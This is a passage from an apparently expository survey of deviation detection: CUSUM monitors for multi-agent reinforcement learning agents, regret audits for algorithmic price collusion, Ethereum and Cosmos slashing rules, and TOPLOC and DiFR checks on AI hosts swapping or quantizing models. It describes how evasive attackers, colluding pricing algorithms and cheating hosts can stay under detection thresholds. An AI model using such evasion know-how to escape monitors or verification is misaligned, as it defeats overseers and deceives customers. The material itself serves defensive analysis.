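| Three hunters and a prey | 0.980 | 0.960 |
| Foraging, 5 agents | 0.979 | 0.873 |

In the larger StarCraft battle, where episodes last up to 150 steps, the agents detected both attacks in under 10 steps on average, with almost no false alarms. When the attack began at a random point in the first half of the episode, detection took up to about 20 steps. The agents average scores over the whole episode, so good behaviour at the start again partly offsets later deviations. Averaging over only the most recent steps would limit this effect, but Kazari and colleagues found that short windows slowed detection, because scores over a short window vary so much that the threshold has to be very low to avoid false alarms.

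Kazari and colleagues also trained an attacker that knew the detector and was rewarded for keeping its scores normal. In most tasks, it could hide only by behaving almost like the original agent, so it did little damage. In the foraging task, however, it did as much damage as an attacker that made no attempt to hide, and the other agents detected it only about 20% of the time. Kazari and colleagues suggest that the agents' observations may have too little in common for them to judge each other, or that the task depends on such precise coordination that a small change ruins it. In the second case, any practical tolerance margin would allow harm.

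### A CUSUM for actions on a continuous scale

The 2023 score does not detect an agent that always takes the most likely action, because that agent gets a perfect 0. On the shared channel, a device that never transmits would look more normal than an honest one, which averages −0.28. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025) fixed this in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which also extended the method to robots and other agents whose actions are quantities, such as the force applied to each joint.

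The network now predicts a normal distribution for the teammate's action. The score z is minus half the squared distance between the action and the predicted mean, measured relative to the predicted spread and correlations. If an action consists of d numbers and the prediction is right, z has mean −d/2 and variance d/2 in every situation. A monitor can therefore watch for a shift in the mean of z even though the predictions change at every step.

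It does so with two CUSUMs, one for scores that are too low and one for scores that are too high. The first is

c = max(0, previous c + (mean − z)/(standard deviation) − w),

and the second reverses the sign of the difference. An alarm follows when either exceeds its threshold. Unlike most of the rules so far, this one has separate settings for the tolerance margin, which is w, and the evidence threshold. In one task with d = 4 and w = 0.5, the expected score is −2 with a standard deviation of 1.41. The monitor ignores a lasting fall of up to 0.71. If the average score falls to −4, c rises by about 0.9 per step and would pass a threshold of 10 in 11 steps.

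The table compares three kinds of attack with an attack trained to do as much harm as possible, in each of the four test environments. The detector caught the attack trained for maximum harm with an AUC above 0.99 in all four. Harm is the team reward lost to an attack, as a share of the reward lost to the one trained for maximum harm.

| Environment | Random actions: harm, AUC | Small harmful adjustments: harm, AUC | Attack trained to evade: harm, AUC |
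|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker | 66%, 0.995 | 32%, 0.674 | 89%, 0.929 |
| Tag | 91%, 0.843 | 31%, 0.653 | 99%, 0.988 |
| World Comm | 66%, 0.677 | 27%, 0.884 | 90%, 0.992 |
| Pistonball | 18%, 0.997 | 9%, 0.581 | 91%, 0.907 |

Kazari and colleagues conclude that only attacks with very limited impact can escape detection, and they call the loss from random actions in World Comm negligible. Their figures do not support this. Random actions in World Comm cause two-thirds of the greatest loss, and the detector does only moderately better than chance. Small adjustments in Multiwalker and Tag cause nearly a third of the greatest loss at similar detection rates. Attacks trained to evade detection are easier to catch but do far more harm, so these results do not show how much an attacker could achieve while staying hidden.

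The false alarm rates in both papers apply to single episodes of at most 200 steps. For continuous operation, a designer would need to know the average time between false alarms. The usual formulas for this average assume that scores are independent from step to step, which is not true in these environments, so the designer would have to measure it. In the experiments, an alarm from any one teammate was enough to flag a deviation. Requiring two or more teammates to agree would reduce false alarms, but only to the extent that they make different prediction errors.

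Kazari and Dán, with Kanellopoulos, also applied quickest detection to correlated equilibria in *Quickest Detection of Adversarial Attacks against Correlated Equilibria* (2025). An attack on the shared device that recommends actions can lead honest agents to harm one another, and it can be hard to notice. For example, if two crossing roads should each have a green light half the time, an attacker could show green to both at once and then red to both. Each driver would still see green half the time, so no test of one road's signals alone could reveal the change. A monitor would have to compare both roads' signals, and a single time slot with two greens would then prove a deviation, because the protocol gives that outcome probability zero.

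## Regret audits of pricing algorithms

In the cases so far, the agents had agreed to cooperate and the monitor looked for those that broke the agreement. For a competition regulator, an agreement between sellers is itself the deviation. The protocol requires each seller to set prices in its own interest, given what its rivals charge. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposed a way to check compliance from the data that a pricing algorithm collects, without reading its code or searching for messages between sellers.

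### Missed profit as a sign of coordination

A cartel member could earn more in the current round by undercutting its rivals, but it holds back for fear of retaliation. The audit adds up these missed gains as calibrated regret, which is the most a seller could have gained per round by choosing a replacement for each price it charged, with its rivals' prices left as they were. In symbols, it is

R = Σ_p max_q average of π_t(p) × [profit at q − profit at p],

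where π_t(p) is the probability with which the algorithm chose price p in round t, q is the replacement, and the average runs over all rounds.

Suppose a seller can charge 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, and each unit costs it 0.1. Its rival charges 0.8. The seller would sell to 80%, 60% and 30% of customers at these prices, earning profits of 0.24, 0.30 and 0.21 per round. It charges 0.8 in 90% of rounds and each of the other prices in 5%. Replacing 0.8 with 0.6 would gain 0.09 in 90% of rounds, and replacing 0.4 with 0.6 would gain 0.06 in 5%. The calibrated regret is 0.081 + 0.003 = 0.084, more than a quarter of the best available profit.

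If every seller's calibrated regret is at most ε, the record of prices is an approximate correlated equilibrium of the single-round game. A seller with low regret is charging close to its best price, so Hartline and colleagues accept low regret as evidence of competition. High regret is weaker evidence of collusion, because a seller may be bad at setting prices.

Like the test for profitable alternatives in the previous section, the audit would flag two players who cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma because each fears the other's response, and a regulator should want them flagged.

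Sellers do not fail the audit merely because their prices move together. Hotels in a business district, for example, all charge more during the week because they know that demand is higher then. Calibrated regret allows for such knowledge because it compares each price with alternatives only in the rounds where the seller charged that price.

External regret, which compares a seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned, is easier to evade than calibrated regret. In an example from the 2024 paper, a seller with a cost of 0.1 can recognise customers who value both sellers' goods at no more than 0.5. It charges them 0.3 and everyone else 0.66, the same high price as its rival. It earns about 0.178 per round, slightly more than the 0.177 from the best single price, so it has no external regret. But lowering only the 0.66 price to 0.60 would raise its profit to 0.191, and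 calibrated regret includes that gain.

The problem can arise without private information. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) constructs a market with no private information in which one seller manipulates a rival that uses a common type of learning algorithm. Both sellers earn more than in any correlated equilibrium, yet their external regret approaches zero.

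### From sales records to a verdict

For every round, the seller gives the auditor the probability its algorithm assigned to each price, the price it drew, and the quantity it sold at that price. The auditor then has to estimate how much the seller would have sold at the other prices.

The method gives more weight to rare observations. In the example, the seller charges a price of 0.6 in 5% of rounds and sells 0.6 units each time. The auditor divides those sales by 0.05, which gives 12, and enters zero for that price in all other rounds. The average over all rounds is 0.05 × 12 = 0.6, which matches the units sold each time the seller charges that price. If the seller charges a price very rarely, its entries are a few very large numbers among many zeros, so the average takes a long time to settle.

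The auditor may not know the seller's cost either. Sales do not depend on the cost, so the auditor can calculate the regret for every cost in a range it considers possible and take the lowest regret, which Hartline and colleagues call the plausible regret.

| Assumed cost | Profit at 0.4 | Profit at 0.6 | Profit at 0.8 | Calibrated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (true cost) | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.084 |
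| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.058 |
| 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.032 |
| 0.4 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.006 |

The plausible regret is 0.058 if the regulator accepts costs up to 0.2, but falls to 0.006 if it accepts costs up to 0.4, because a seller with a cost of 0.4 would have no reason to charge less than 0.8.

Finally, the auditor adds a margin for sampling error and compares the total with 2r, where r is the regret that the regulator is willing to tolerate. If the rarest price has the same probability π in every round, the margin is

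δ = k × p̄ × (1/π + 1) × √(2 ln(2k²/α) / T),

where k is the number of possible prices, p̄ the highest of them, T the number of rounds and α the permitted chance of error. The seller passes if its estimated plausible regret plus δ is at most 2r.

Unlike most monitors in the earlier cases, this audit treats a seller as non-compliant until the evidence shows otherwise. With little data, δ is large and the seller fails however well it behaved.

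### Pass, fail and the zone between

With enough data, δ is at most r/2. If a seller's regret is at most r, the estimate is then at most r + r/2, except with probability α. Adding the margin δ brings the total to at most 2r, so the seller passes. If the regret is at least 2r, the estimate is at least 2r − δ, and adding δ brings the total to at least 2r, so the seller fails.

| Seller's regret | Verdict |
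|---|---|
| At most r at its true cost | Passes with probability of at least 1 − α |
| At least 2r at every plausible cost | Fails with probability of at least 1 − α |
| Anything else | Passes or fails, with no guarantee |

The audit always returns a pass or a fail, so near the minimum sample size, chance can decide the verdict for a seller with a regret of 1.5r at every plausible cost. With more data, the margin shrinks and sellers with regret increasingly close to 2r pass reliably, so the effective tolerance in a long audit is nearer to 2r than to r.

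The two guarantees also refer to different costs. A seller whose prices are collusive given its true cost but look competitive at another plausible cost falls in the last row and will usually pass the audit.

The number of rounds required for δ to fall to r/2 is

T = 8 ln(2k²/α) × (k p̄/r)² × (1/π + 1)².

The formula in both papers gives a quarter of this number, but their proofs use the margin of r/2, which requires the full number. The requirement for the three-price seller is as follows.

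| Tolerated regret r | Confidence | Probability of the rarest price | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 95% | 5% | 300 million |
| 0.01 | 95% | 5% | 1.2 billion |
| 0.02 | 99% | 5% | 380 million |
| 0.02 | 95% | 1% | 6.9 billion |

Requiring greater confidence increases the number of rounds needed only slightly, while halving r quadruples it. The frequency of the rarest price matters just as much, since making that price five times as rare multiplies the number of rounds by 23.

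These numbers come from a worst-case inequality. In the example, the standard error of the estimated gain from replacing 0.8 with 0.6 is about 1.2/√T, so roughly 130,000 rounds would keep that estimate within 0.01 of the truth. But the seller cannot benefit from this because the rule includes the cautious margin, so even a seller with no regret needs about 19 million rounds before δ alone falls to the pass mark of 0.04. A less cautious margin would be the most useful improvement to the audit.

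Regret is also averaged over the whole record, so a seller can collude occasionally and still be entitled to pass. With r = 0.02, a seller that otherwise prices perfectly could charge the cartel price in about a fifth of rounds. Shorter audits would limit this but provide less data. Repeated audits would need a correction for repeated testing, and Hartline and colleagues leave continuous auditing to future work.

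### Pessimistic regret and the burden of proof

The 2024 audit requires the algorithm to give every price a nonzero probability in every round. If an algorithm doesn't do this, it can be modified to pick a price at random in a fraction kπ of rounds. This adds at most kπ to the regret if no price is above 1.

The actual cost can be much smaller. A seller in the example that mostly charges 0.6 loses 0.0075 per round, or 2.5% of its profit, by trying 0.4 and 0.8 in 5% of rounds each. Trying each in 1% of rounds reduces the loss to 0.5% of profit but requires a sample of 6.9 billion rounds, as the table shows. A seller that relies on the general guarantee has to keep kπ below r, and the required sample size then grows with 1/r⁴.

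Sellers may also have good reasons to avoid certain prices, such as preferring 2.99 to 3.00 or knowing from experience that a price will not work. In 2025, Hartline and colleagues therefore dropped the requirement and replaced the missing sales figures with the worst case for the seller. Customers do not buy more when the price rises, so sales at an untried price cannot exceed sales at the next lower price the seller did try. If the seller tried no lower price, the auditor assumes every customer would have bought. The result is the pessimistic regret, the highest regret consistent with the data. The auditor still takes the lowest value over all plausible costs and adds the error margin, which now depends only on the prices the seller used.

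Suppose an honest seller with a cost of 0.1 always charges 0.6, its best price, and sells to 60% of customers. The auditor has to assume that it would have sold to just as many at 0.8, for a profit of 0.42 instead of 0.30. The pessimistic regret is therefore 0.12, and the seller fails even with unlimited data. The seller never has to try 0.4, because selling to every customer at that price would only match its current profit. If it tries 0.8 in 5% of rounds, it loses 0.0045 per round instead of 0.0075, and its pessimistic regret falls to 0.0045. An untried price of 3.00 also matters little to a seller that charges 2.99, since it could add at most 0.01 per sale.

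The seller bears the burden of proof because no calculation can recover what would have happened at a price nobody tried. Two markets may differ only in that respect and still produce identical records. Hartline and colleagues prove that any method that reliably avoids understating regret must report at least the pessimistic regret, so in the long run their audit is as lenient as such a method can be.

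They also show that if the algorithm's probabilities change slowly, an auditor can replace them with the share of rounds in which the seller charged each price over a short period. Nobody has yet designed a test of whether the probabilities change slowly enough.

### High prices with little measurable regret

The main experiment in the 2025 paper shows that uncertainty about sellers' costs can hide prices above the competitive level. Two sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 chose among 19 prices from 0.05 to 0.95, using a simple form of Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value. The researchers ran the experiment 100 times, for a million rounds each. In most runs the sellers settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65. The most profitable correlated equilibrium has prices of 0.50 and 0.55, so customers paid almost a fifth more than under competition. The sellers' profits rose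 from 0.159 and 0.114 to 0.169 and 0.122.

At the first seller's true cost of 0.1, its estimated regret was about 0.012, twice the example threshold of 0.006. At an assumed cost of 0.3, the estimate was about 0.003, below the threshold. A regulator that considers 0.3 plausible would therefore pass the seller, even though nobody had given the algorithm a false cost. Hartline and colleagues reply that the regulator should investigate which costs are reasonable in the industry, and that software vendors could be required to log the costs their clients enter.

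Better cost information would only partly solve the problem, because the missed gain is small even at the true cost. When the rival charges 0.65, a price of 0.50 would earn the first seller about 0.175 instead of 0.169. An audit that tolerated a regret of 0.01 would miss this gain of 0.006, and would therefore miss a 20% increase in the price. Regret measures what the seller gives up, which may be far less than what its customers lose.

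A threshold strict enough to catch this case requires a very large amount of data. The algorithms explored in 1% of rounds, so if they explored all prices equally, each rarely used price had about a 0.05% chance of being chosen in a given round. By the audit's formula, the margin δ after a million rounds is then about 150 at 95% confidence, even though no price exceeds 0.95. Including that margin would make every seller fail, so the experiment's verdicts apply only to the estimates without it. Reducing δ to a quarter of the 0.006 threshold, as the guarantee requires, would take about ten quadrillion rounds. The 2025 paper acknowledges the large sample requirement and recommends the audit for online markets with very frequent sales.

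Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*. In their model, one seller uses an algorithm with vanishing calibrated regret, and the other draws its prices from a fixed distribution. The second seller never reacts to the first, so it cannot threaten retaliation. Prices can still stay near the monopoly level, and both sellers profit. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that some such pairs of algorithms are a Nash equilibrium, so neither seller would gain by switching algorithms.

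In a simple example, two sellers have no production costs, and customers pay up to 1 and buy from the cheaper seller. The second seller charges 0.4 in a random half of rounds and 1 in the rest. The first seller could sell in every round by charging just under 0.4, but its algorithm learns to charge just under 1, which sells in only half the rounds but earns almost 0.5 per round on average. The second seller earns an average of 0.2 per round, and customers pay about 0.7 on average, although competition would push the price close to zero.

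The first seller would pass the audit because it has done as well as it could in its situation. The second would fail because undercutting the first seller in every round would have raised its profit by nearly 0.8. Hartline and colleagues reply that the audit therefore catches the scheme, and Arunachaleswaran and colleagues agree that prices become competitive when both sellers have vanishing calibrated regret. So the audit has to cover every significant seller in a market. If the second seller is exempt or outside the regulator's reach, the first seller's pass is little evidence that prices are competitive.

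### Honest sellers that fail

An honest seller with a poor algorithm can have as much regret as a cartel member. Hartline and colleagues accept this but argue that a business has no good reason to use an algorithm that fails to optimise when better ones are readily available. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews such algorithms and includes a way to convert any algorithm with vanishing external regret into one with vanishing calibrated regret. For payoffs between 0 and 1 and k possible prices, one standard algorithm keeps expected external regret below 2√(ln k/n) after n rounds. With three prices, this bound falls to 0.02 after about 11,000 rounds. Calibrated regret falls more slowly, as does the regret of a seller that sees only its own sales. A competent seller may still learn good prices long before it has enough data to prove that it has done so.

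The reply is less convincing for sellers that charge too little. In the three-price example, a seller that always charges 0.4 has a regret of 0.06 at its true cost, because 0.6 would earn more. The seller may want to attract new customers or keep a product affordable, and neither aim harms buyers. A regulator concerned only with high prices could count only the gains a seller would make by lowering its price.

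The model also assumes that a seller's cost stays the same throughout the audit. For a petrol station whose wholesale price changes every week, those changes in cost could look like pricing mistakes.

Another difficulty is that a seller may foresee its rivals' reactions without any agreement. If it keeps its price at 0.8 because it expects a cut to start a price war, the audit would count the forgone sales as regret. US courts have generally not treated such conduct as illegal in itself. In a 1988 ruling quoted in the 2024 paper, Judge Breyer asked how a court could order a firm to set prices without regard to its competitors' likely reactions. Hartline and colleagues in effect propose a measurable version of that order, and they regard algorithms that plan around rivals' reactions as a problem. Requiring the audit by law would therefore broaden the definition of collusion as well as provide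 a new way to detect it.

The enforcement measures described in the 2025 paper do not rely on regret. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, a supplier of rent-setting software, alleging that landlords used it to share confidential information. San Francisco banned automated rent-setting. A regret audit would be narrower than a ban, because landlords could keep any algorithm whose record passed the audit. It could also apply where sellers share no information, as in the Q-learning experiment.

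## Automatic penalties in networks of validators and AI model hosts

In some networks, software automatically determines whether a participant has broken a rule and collects the fine, whereas a regulator has to bring a case when a pricing algorithm fails an audit. The best-known examples are proof-of-stake blockchains, which are shared records of transactions that many computers maintain without a central operator. Computers called validators vote on which transactions to add and earn rewards for voting. Their operators deposit money as security, and if a validator breaks a rule, the software deducts money from its deposit.

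### A small charge for absence

On Ethereum, a validator deposits at least 32 units of the network's currency, ether (ETH), and votes once in every epoch of 6.4 minutes. Each vote has three parts. The source and target votes settle which blocks of transactions become final, and the head vote identifies the newest block. According to the network's official guide, *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, a validator that misses the source or target vote loses as much as it would have earned, while one that misses the head vote only forgoes the reward. The three parts have weights of 14, 26 and 14. A validator that votes in a share u of epochs therefore earns an amount proportional to

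54u − 40(1 − u),

which is positive as long as u is above 43%.

The rule on missed votes has no evidence threshold, because every missed vote is penalized. Consensys' *Understanding slashing in Ethereum staking* puts the penalty at about 0.000008 ETH per epoch, or 0.0018 ETH per day. Because the penalty is so small, the software can apply it without determining why a validator was absent. The cause may be a power cut or an attack by someone else. In July 2026, according to COINTURK's *Ethereum Foundation, uzaktan tetiklenebilen doğrulayıcı açığını kapattı*, the Ethereum Foundation described a flaw, since fixed, that could have let an attacker crash validators remotely. If the penalty for absence had been large, such an attacker could have used the flaw to make victims pay it.

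The penalty for absence rises only when too many validators are absent for the network to finalize blocks. A block becomes final once validators holding two-thirds of all deposits agree on it. If no block becomes final for more than four epochs, absent validators gradually lose their deposits until the remaining validators hold two-thirds of the total again.

### Why contradictory signatures need almost no tolerance

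Ethereum reserves a harsher penalty, called slashing, for a validator that signs two different blocks for the same 12-second slot or two votes that contradict each other. Slashing removes the validator from the network and confiscates part of its deposit.

Every message carries a signature that only the holder of the validator's secret key can produce, so two contradictory signed messages are enough to prove the offence. A validator that follows the protocol never produces such a pair, so the monitor needs no allowance for chance. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) calls the resulting property accountable safety. If the network's guarantee fails, a cryptographic proof identifies the offenders, with a negligible chance of implicating an honest validator. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) reports that 81% of the offences up to May 2023 were detected within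 ten slots, or two minutes.

Tolerating contradictory votes would weaken the guarantee that final blocks stay final. Two conflicting histories can both become final only if each has votes from validators holding two-thirds of the deposits. Validators holding at least a third of all deposits must then belong to both groups, and each of them has signed contradictory votes.

The signatures don't show whether the key's owner intended the offence. An operator that runs the same key on two machines, perhaps as a backup, can commit it by accident.

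### A penalty that grows with the number of offenders

Ethereum allows for accidents by linking the penalty to the number of validators that offend at about the same time. A slashed validator loses money in three ways:

- It immediately loses 1/4,096 of its balance, the rate in Ethereum's *Beacon chain* specification. On 32 ETH this is 0.0078 ETH.
- For the next 36 days, the software charges it for absence whatever it does, which adds about 0.066 ETH.
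- On day 18 it pays a correlation penalty.

eth2book.info's *Part 2* gives the correlation penalty as

min(B, 3SB/T),

where B is the validator's balance, S is the total balance of all validators slashed in the 18 days before and after, and T is the total of all deposits. Because of the factor 3, validators lose everything once the offenders hold a third of the deposits, which is the smallest share that can make two conflicting histories final. The table uses the total of 38.6 million ETH in CryptoNinjas' *Ethereum Validator Exit Queue Hits 439K ETH After DeFi Exploit Sparks Rush*.

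| Validators slashed together | Correlation penalty on 32 ETH | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.00008 ETH | 0.07 ETH |
| 1% of all deposits | 0.96 ETH | 1.03 ETH |
| 10% of all deposits | 9.6 ETH | 9.7 ETH |
| A third or more | 32 ETH | 32 ETH |

An isolated offender loses about as much as a validator that goes offline for 41 days, although it also has to leave the network.

The number of offenders is a reasonable indicator of how dangerous an offence is but a poor indicator of intent, because a shared fault produces the same pattern as a conspiracy. If a bug in a program used by a third of validators made them all sign contradictory votes, they would lose their entire deposits even though nobody had planned an attack. Ethereum's guide gives this risk as a reason for validators to use a variety of programs.

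The initial penalty used to be 1/32 of a validator's balance, or 1 ETH for a balance of 32 ETH. Chorus One's *Ethereum’s Pectra Upgrade* explains that an upgrade in 2025 raised the largest balance a validator can hold from 32 to 2,048 ETH. At the old rate, a single accident would have cost the largest validators 64 ETH at once, compared with 0.5 ETH now.

### Nineteen hours offline on Cosmos

The Cosmos Hub, another proof-of-stake network, does use a threshold for absence. If a validator signs fewer than 5% of the last 10,000 blocks, it loses 0.01% of its stake and the software suspends it for at least ten minutes. Explorers Guru lists these settings under version 15.2.0 of the network's software, and validators may have voted to change them since.

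The settings are based on 4.36 million blocks a year, or one every 7.2 seconds, so the window covers about 20 hours. A validator with a perfect record can go offline for 9,500 blocks, or about 19 hours, without a sanction. One that signs only every twentieth block can also avoid a sanction indefinitely, even though it misses the equivalent of 347 days of blocks a year.

The wide margin gives an operator time to repair a machine, since real failures tend to be outages that last for hours. Random misses alone would not require it, because a validator that missed 1% of blocks at random would average 100 misses per window and practically never come near 9,500. Because the rule counts blocks, the operator has less time if the network gets faster. At five seconds per block, the operator would have 13 hours.

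A Cosmos validator that signs two contradictory blocks loses 5% of its stake, 500 times the penalty for downtime, and is permanently excluded. Cosmos applies this penalty only once per validator, however many blocks are involved, so that one misconfigured device does not make a validator lose its whole stake. Cronos, which uses the same penalty software, lists a minimum of 50% of blocks signed and a suspension of eight hours, but takes no money for either offence. Polkadot's *Offenses and slashes* describes penalties from 0.01% to 100% of the stake, depending on severity.

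### Who has paid

Slashing is rare. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* counted 248 cases up to May 2023, 230 involving votes and 18 involving blocks. By September 2025 the total was still below 500 out of 1.2 million validators, according to AMBCrypto. Operators who ran the same keys on two machines appear to have caused every case but one, according to eth2book.info. The exception was an attack on a service that relays blocks.

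Two accidents account for more than a fifth of all slashing cases. In February 2021, a technical fault at the company Staked led to the slashing of 75 validators, at a total cost of about 18 ETH, according to The Block's *Seventy-five Eth2 validators got slashed this week due to a bug* (2021). In September 2025, Ethereum slashed 39 validators according to Cryptonewz (2025), or 40 according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing*. Routine maintenance at the staking company Ankr triggered one group of offences. Another group of validators had moved from a different company two months earlier, and investigators believe that a second copy of them was still running. EthStaker's *Mass Slashing Event 10 Sep 2025* (2025) attributes the slashings to operator error, not the software.

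CryptoSlate reported that one of these validators lost 0.3 ETH. At the current rate, a validator would need a balance of about 1,200 ETH to receive an initial penalty that large. The figure could instead be the total for the whole group, since initial penalties on 40 validators with 32 ETH each come to 0.31 ETH.

Ethereum almost never penalizes a validator for an offence it didn't commit, but nearly all the penalized validators broke the rules by mistake. Benjamin Edgington, who wrote eth2book.info, argued for abolishing the initial penalty because it mainly hurt small operators with badly configured machines. The 2025 upgrade cut it by more than 99%. However, the rarity of deliberate offences doesn't justify abolishing the sanction altogether, just as it doesn't justify abolishing price wars in the Green–Porter model.

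### Why exact matching fails for AI hosts

Similar networks exist for running AI models. Many customers pay a host to run an open-weight model, which anyone can download. A host can save money by secretly substituting a smaller model or by quantizing the model, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits. The obvious check is to run the same input through a trusted copy of the original model and compare the results.

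Honest hosts would often fail this check. Computers round after each addition, so the total depends slightly on the order of the additions. That order varies with the chip, the software and the number of other requests the host is processing. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a test that sent the same prompt to one model 1,000 times with random choice switched off and got 80 different answers. Unlike a contradictory signature, a contradictory answer from a model does not prove a violation, because rounding alone may have caused it.

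### TOPLOC: comparing the largest internal values

In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the host records a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. For every 32 tokens (words or parts of words), the host takes the 128 largest values in the model's last layer and compresses them into 258 bytes. The verifier runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares the values. This is much faster than generating the text because the verifier can process all the tokens at once.

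Computers store each value as an exponent, which gives its order of magnitude, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. A fingerprint fails if any of these limits is exceeded:

- More than 38 of the 128 exponents differ.
- Where the exponents match, the mantissas differ by more than 10 units on average.
- The median difference between those mantissas is more than 8 units.

The method uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. In 2,000 honest responses, 99.5% of exponents matched among the 128 largest values, compared with 91.5% among all 4,096.

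Ong and colleagues chose the limits after measuring how much honest setups differ. They tested three models on two types of graphics processor (GPU), using three programs for computing attention, one step of the calculation.

| What differed between host and verifier | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| GPU type or number of GPUs | At most 20 |
| Attention program | At most 28 |
| Hidden instruction added to the prompt | At least 67 |
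| Model | At least 125 |

The limit of 38 separates the honest setups from the altered ones without error, but Ong and colleagues set the limits using these same measurements, so the result is not an independent test. The GPU tests used 400 prompts. If each of the three models answered all 400, zero false alarms in 1,200 responses would still be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 0.25%.

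Smaller changes are harder to detect. Switching from the usual 16-bit numbers to 8-bit numbers made so little difference that Ong and colleagues doubt the test can detect it reliably unless the host and verifier use the same hardware and software. A host can also generate the text with a cheaper model and use the correct model only to compute the fingerprints. A customer could search for prompts that magnify rounding errors and make an honest host fail. If failure costs the host its deposit, a competitor has a reason to do this.

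### DiFR: sharing the random numbers

Karvonen and colleagues also check the choice of tokens. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the host's software adds a random number to each score and picks the highest total. If the verifier uses the same starting seed, it generates the same random numbers and should pick the same token. The shared seed therefore determines almost every choice in an otherwise random protocol. In the tests, over 98% of tokens matched.

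When the tokens differ, the Token-DiFR method measures the margin between the verifier's total for its own token and its total for the host's token. If the totals are 5.02 and 5.00, the margin is 0.02, and rounding could easily have reversed the order, but rounding would not explain a margin of 3. The verifier caps extreme margins, averages them over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold set using results from honest machines.

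Tests that don't use the seed can only check whether the text looks typical of the model. Karvonen and colleagues defeated one such test by quantizing the model and then adjusting its temperature, the setting that controls how random its choices are, until the average looked normal. Token-DiFR still detected the change.

The main tests covered three models, 2,000 prompts and two GPU types. Karvonen and colleagues report a version of the AUC (the detection score from the section on continuous monitoring) that counts only false alarm rates of up to 1%. The figures below are their scores for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models, converted into the average share of deviating batches detected within that range.

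| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit model | 8-bit storage of earlier results | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | over 99% | 59% | 8% | under 1% |
| 300 | 100% | 95% | 18% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 44% | 0% |
| 3,000 | 100% | 100% | 86% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The paper's main claim is an AUC above 0.999 for a 4-bit model within 300 tokens. AUC averages the detection rate over all false alarm rates, including ones far too high for a sanction.

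A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed internal values, as TOPLOC does. It needs two to four tokens to detect a 4-bit model and about 16 to detect the 8-bit storage, and it transmits 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC. Like TOPLOC, it cannot check how the host chose its tokens.

### When the honest range moves

The temperature change went undetected because the honest comparison group included both GPU types, and the differences between them concealed it. When host and verifier used the same setup, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change. The margins measured for Qwen3-30B-A3B on a verifier with an H200 GPU show how much honest setups can vary.

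| Host's setup | Average margin | Exceeded by 1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, same setup as the verifier | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Honest, older A100 GPU | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| Honest, different software (HuggingFace) | 0.06 | 2.26 |
| 8-bit storage of earlier results | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| 4-bit model | 0.05 | 1.35 |

On the largest model, an honest host running the HuggingFace software looked worse than a host that had quantized the whole model to 4 bits. Karvonen and colleagues excluded this software from the honest group in their main analysis of that model, and they say users must decide whether to accept such differences. The software made almost no difference on the two smaller models, so a threshold calibrated on one model may not suit another.

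When a new chip or software update comes out, early adopters may therefore fail if the network keeps its old threshold. Widening the range to include them may stop the network from detecting smaller violations. The network could set a separate threshold for each registered setup, but a dishonest host could then claim to use the noisier hardware. In the table, an A100 host and a host with 8-bit storage have the same average margin.

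Karvonen and colleagues suggest a simpler approach of choosing a small change that users would accept, such as the 8-bit storage, and flagging only hosts that diverge more than that. This makes the tolerance margin explicit, but it also lets hosts make that change without being flagged.

An update can also make many honest hosts fail on the same day. A penalty that rises with the number of offenders, like Ethereum's, would then be harshest when faulty calibration is the most likely explanation for the failures.

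Differences in how hosts interpret a protocol can matter as much as rounding. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues audited five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Two had scores consistent with the precision they advertised, and three diverged more. At least two of those three used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the gap, but automatic fines would have punished those hosts as if they had cheated.

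### Whether the error rates justify taking a deposit

*INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes the training of a model with help from untrusted computers, combines TOPLOC with rewards and penalties. The network checks batches of work at random, and hosts do not know which ones. If the network checks a share c of batches and always detects cheating when it looks, a loss of L deters a host that would save g per batch when

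c × L ≥ g.

Suppose a host earns 1 per batch, could save 0.3 by quantizing, and faces checks on 2% of batches. Losing 15 per failed check is enough to deter it from quantizing. With a false alarm rate of 1% per check, an honest host loses an average of 0.02 × 0.01 × 15 = 0.003 per batch, or 0.3% of its income, which is tolerable. But if each failed check cost the host a deposit worth 10,000 batches of income, an honest host would lose an average of 2 per batch, twice what it earns, and so would not join.

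Confiscation requires a false alarm rate far below 1% per check. At 1%, a host checked once a day has a 97% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Reducing that chance to 1% requires a rate of about 1 in 36,000 checks. The DiFR tests cannot show whether the method achieves this. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the half of the data reserved for testing contains only about 31 separate batches of 10,000 tokens per setup. Karvonen and colleagues also assembled batches from randomly chosen tokens, whereas a real host's errors may cluster in particular responses, which would make false alarms more frequent.

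A network could collect the missing evidence. About 109,000 honest batches without a false alarm would support a rate of 1 in 36,000, provided the batches were independent. At 10,000 tokens each, that is 1.1 billion tokens, which would cost a few thousand dollars at the prices Karvonen and colleagues quote. The network would have to repeat the test for every model and setup, and after each update that changes the calculations.

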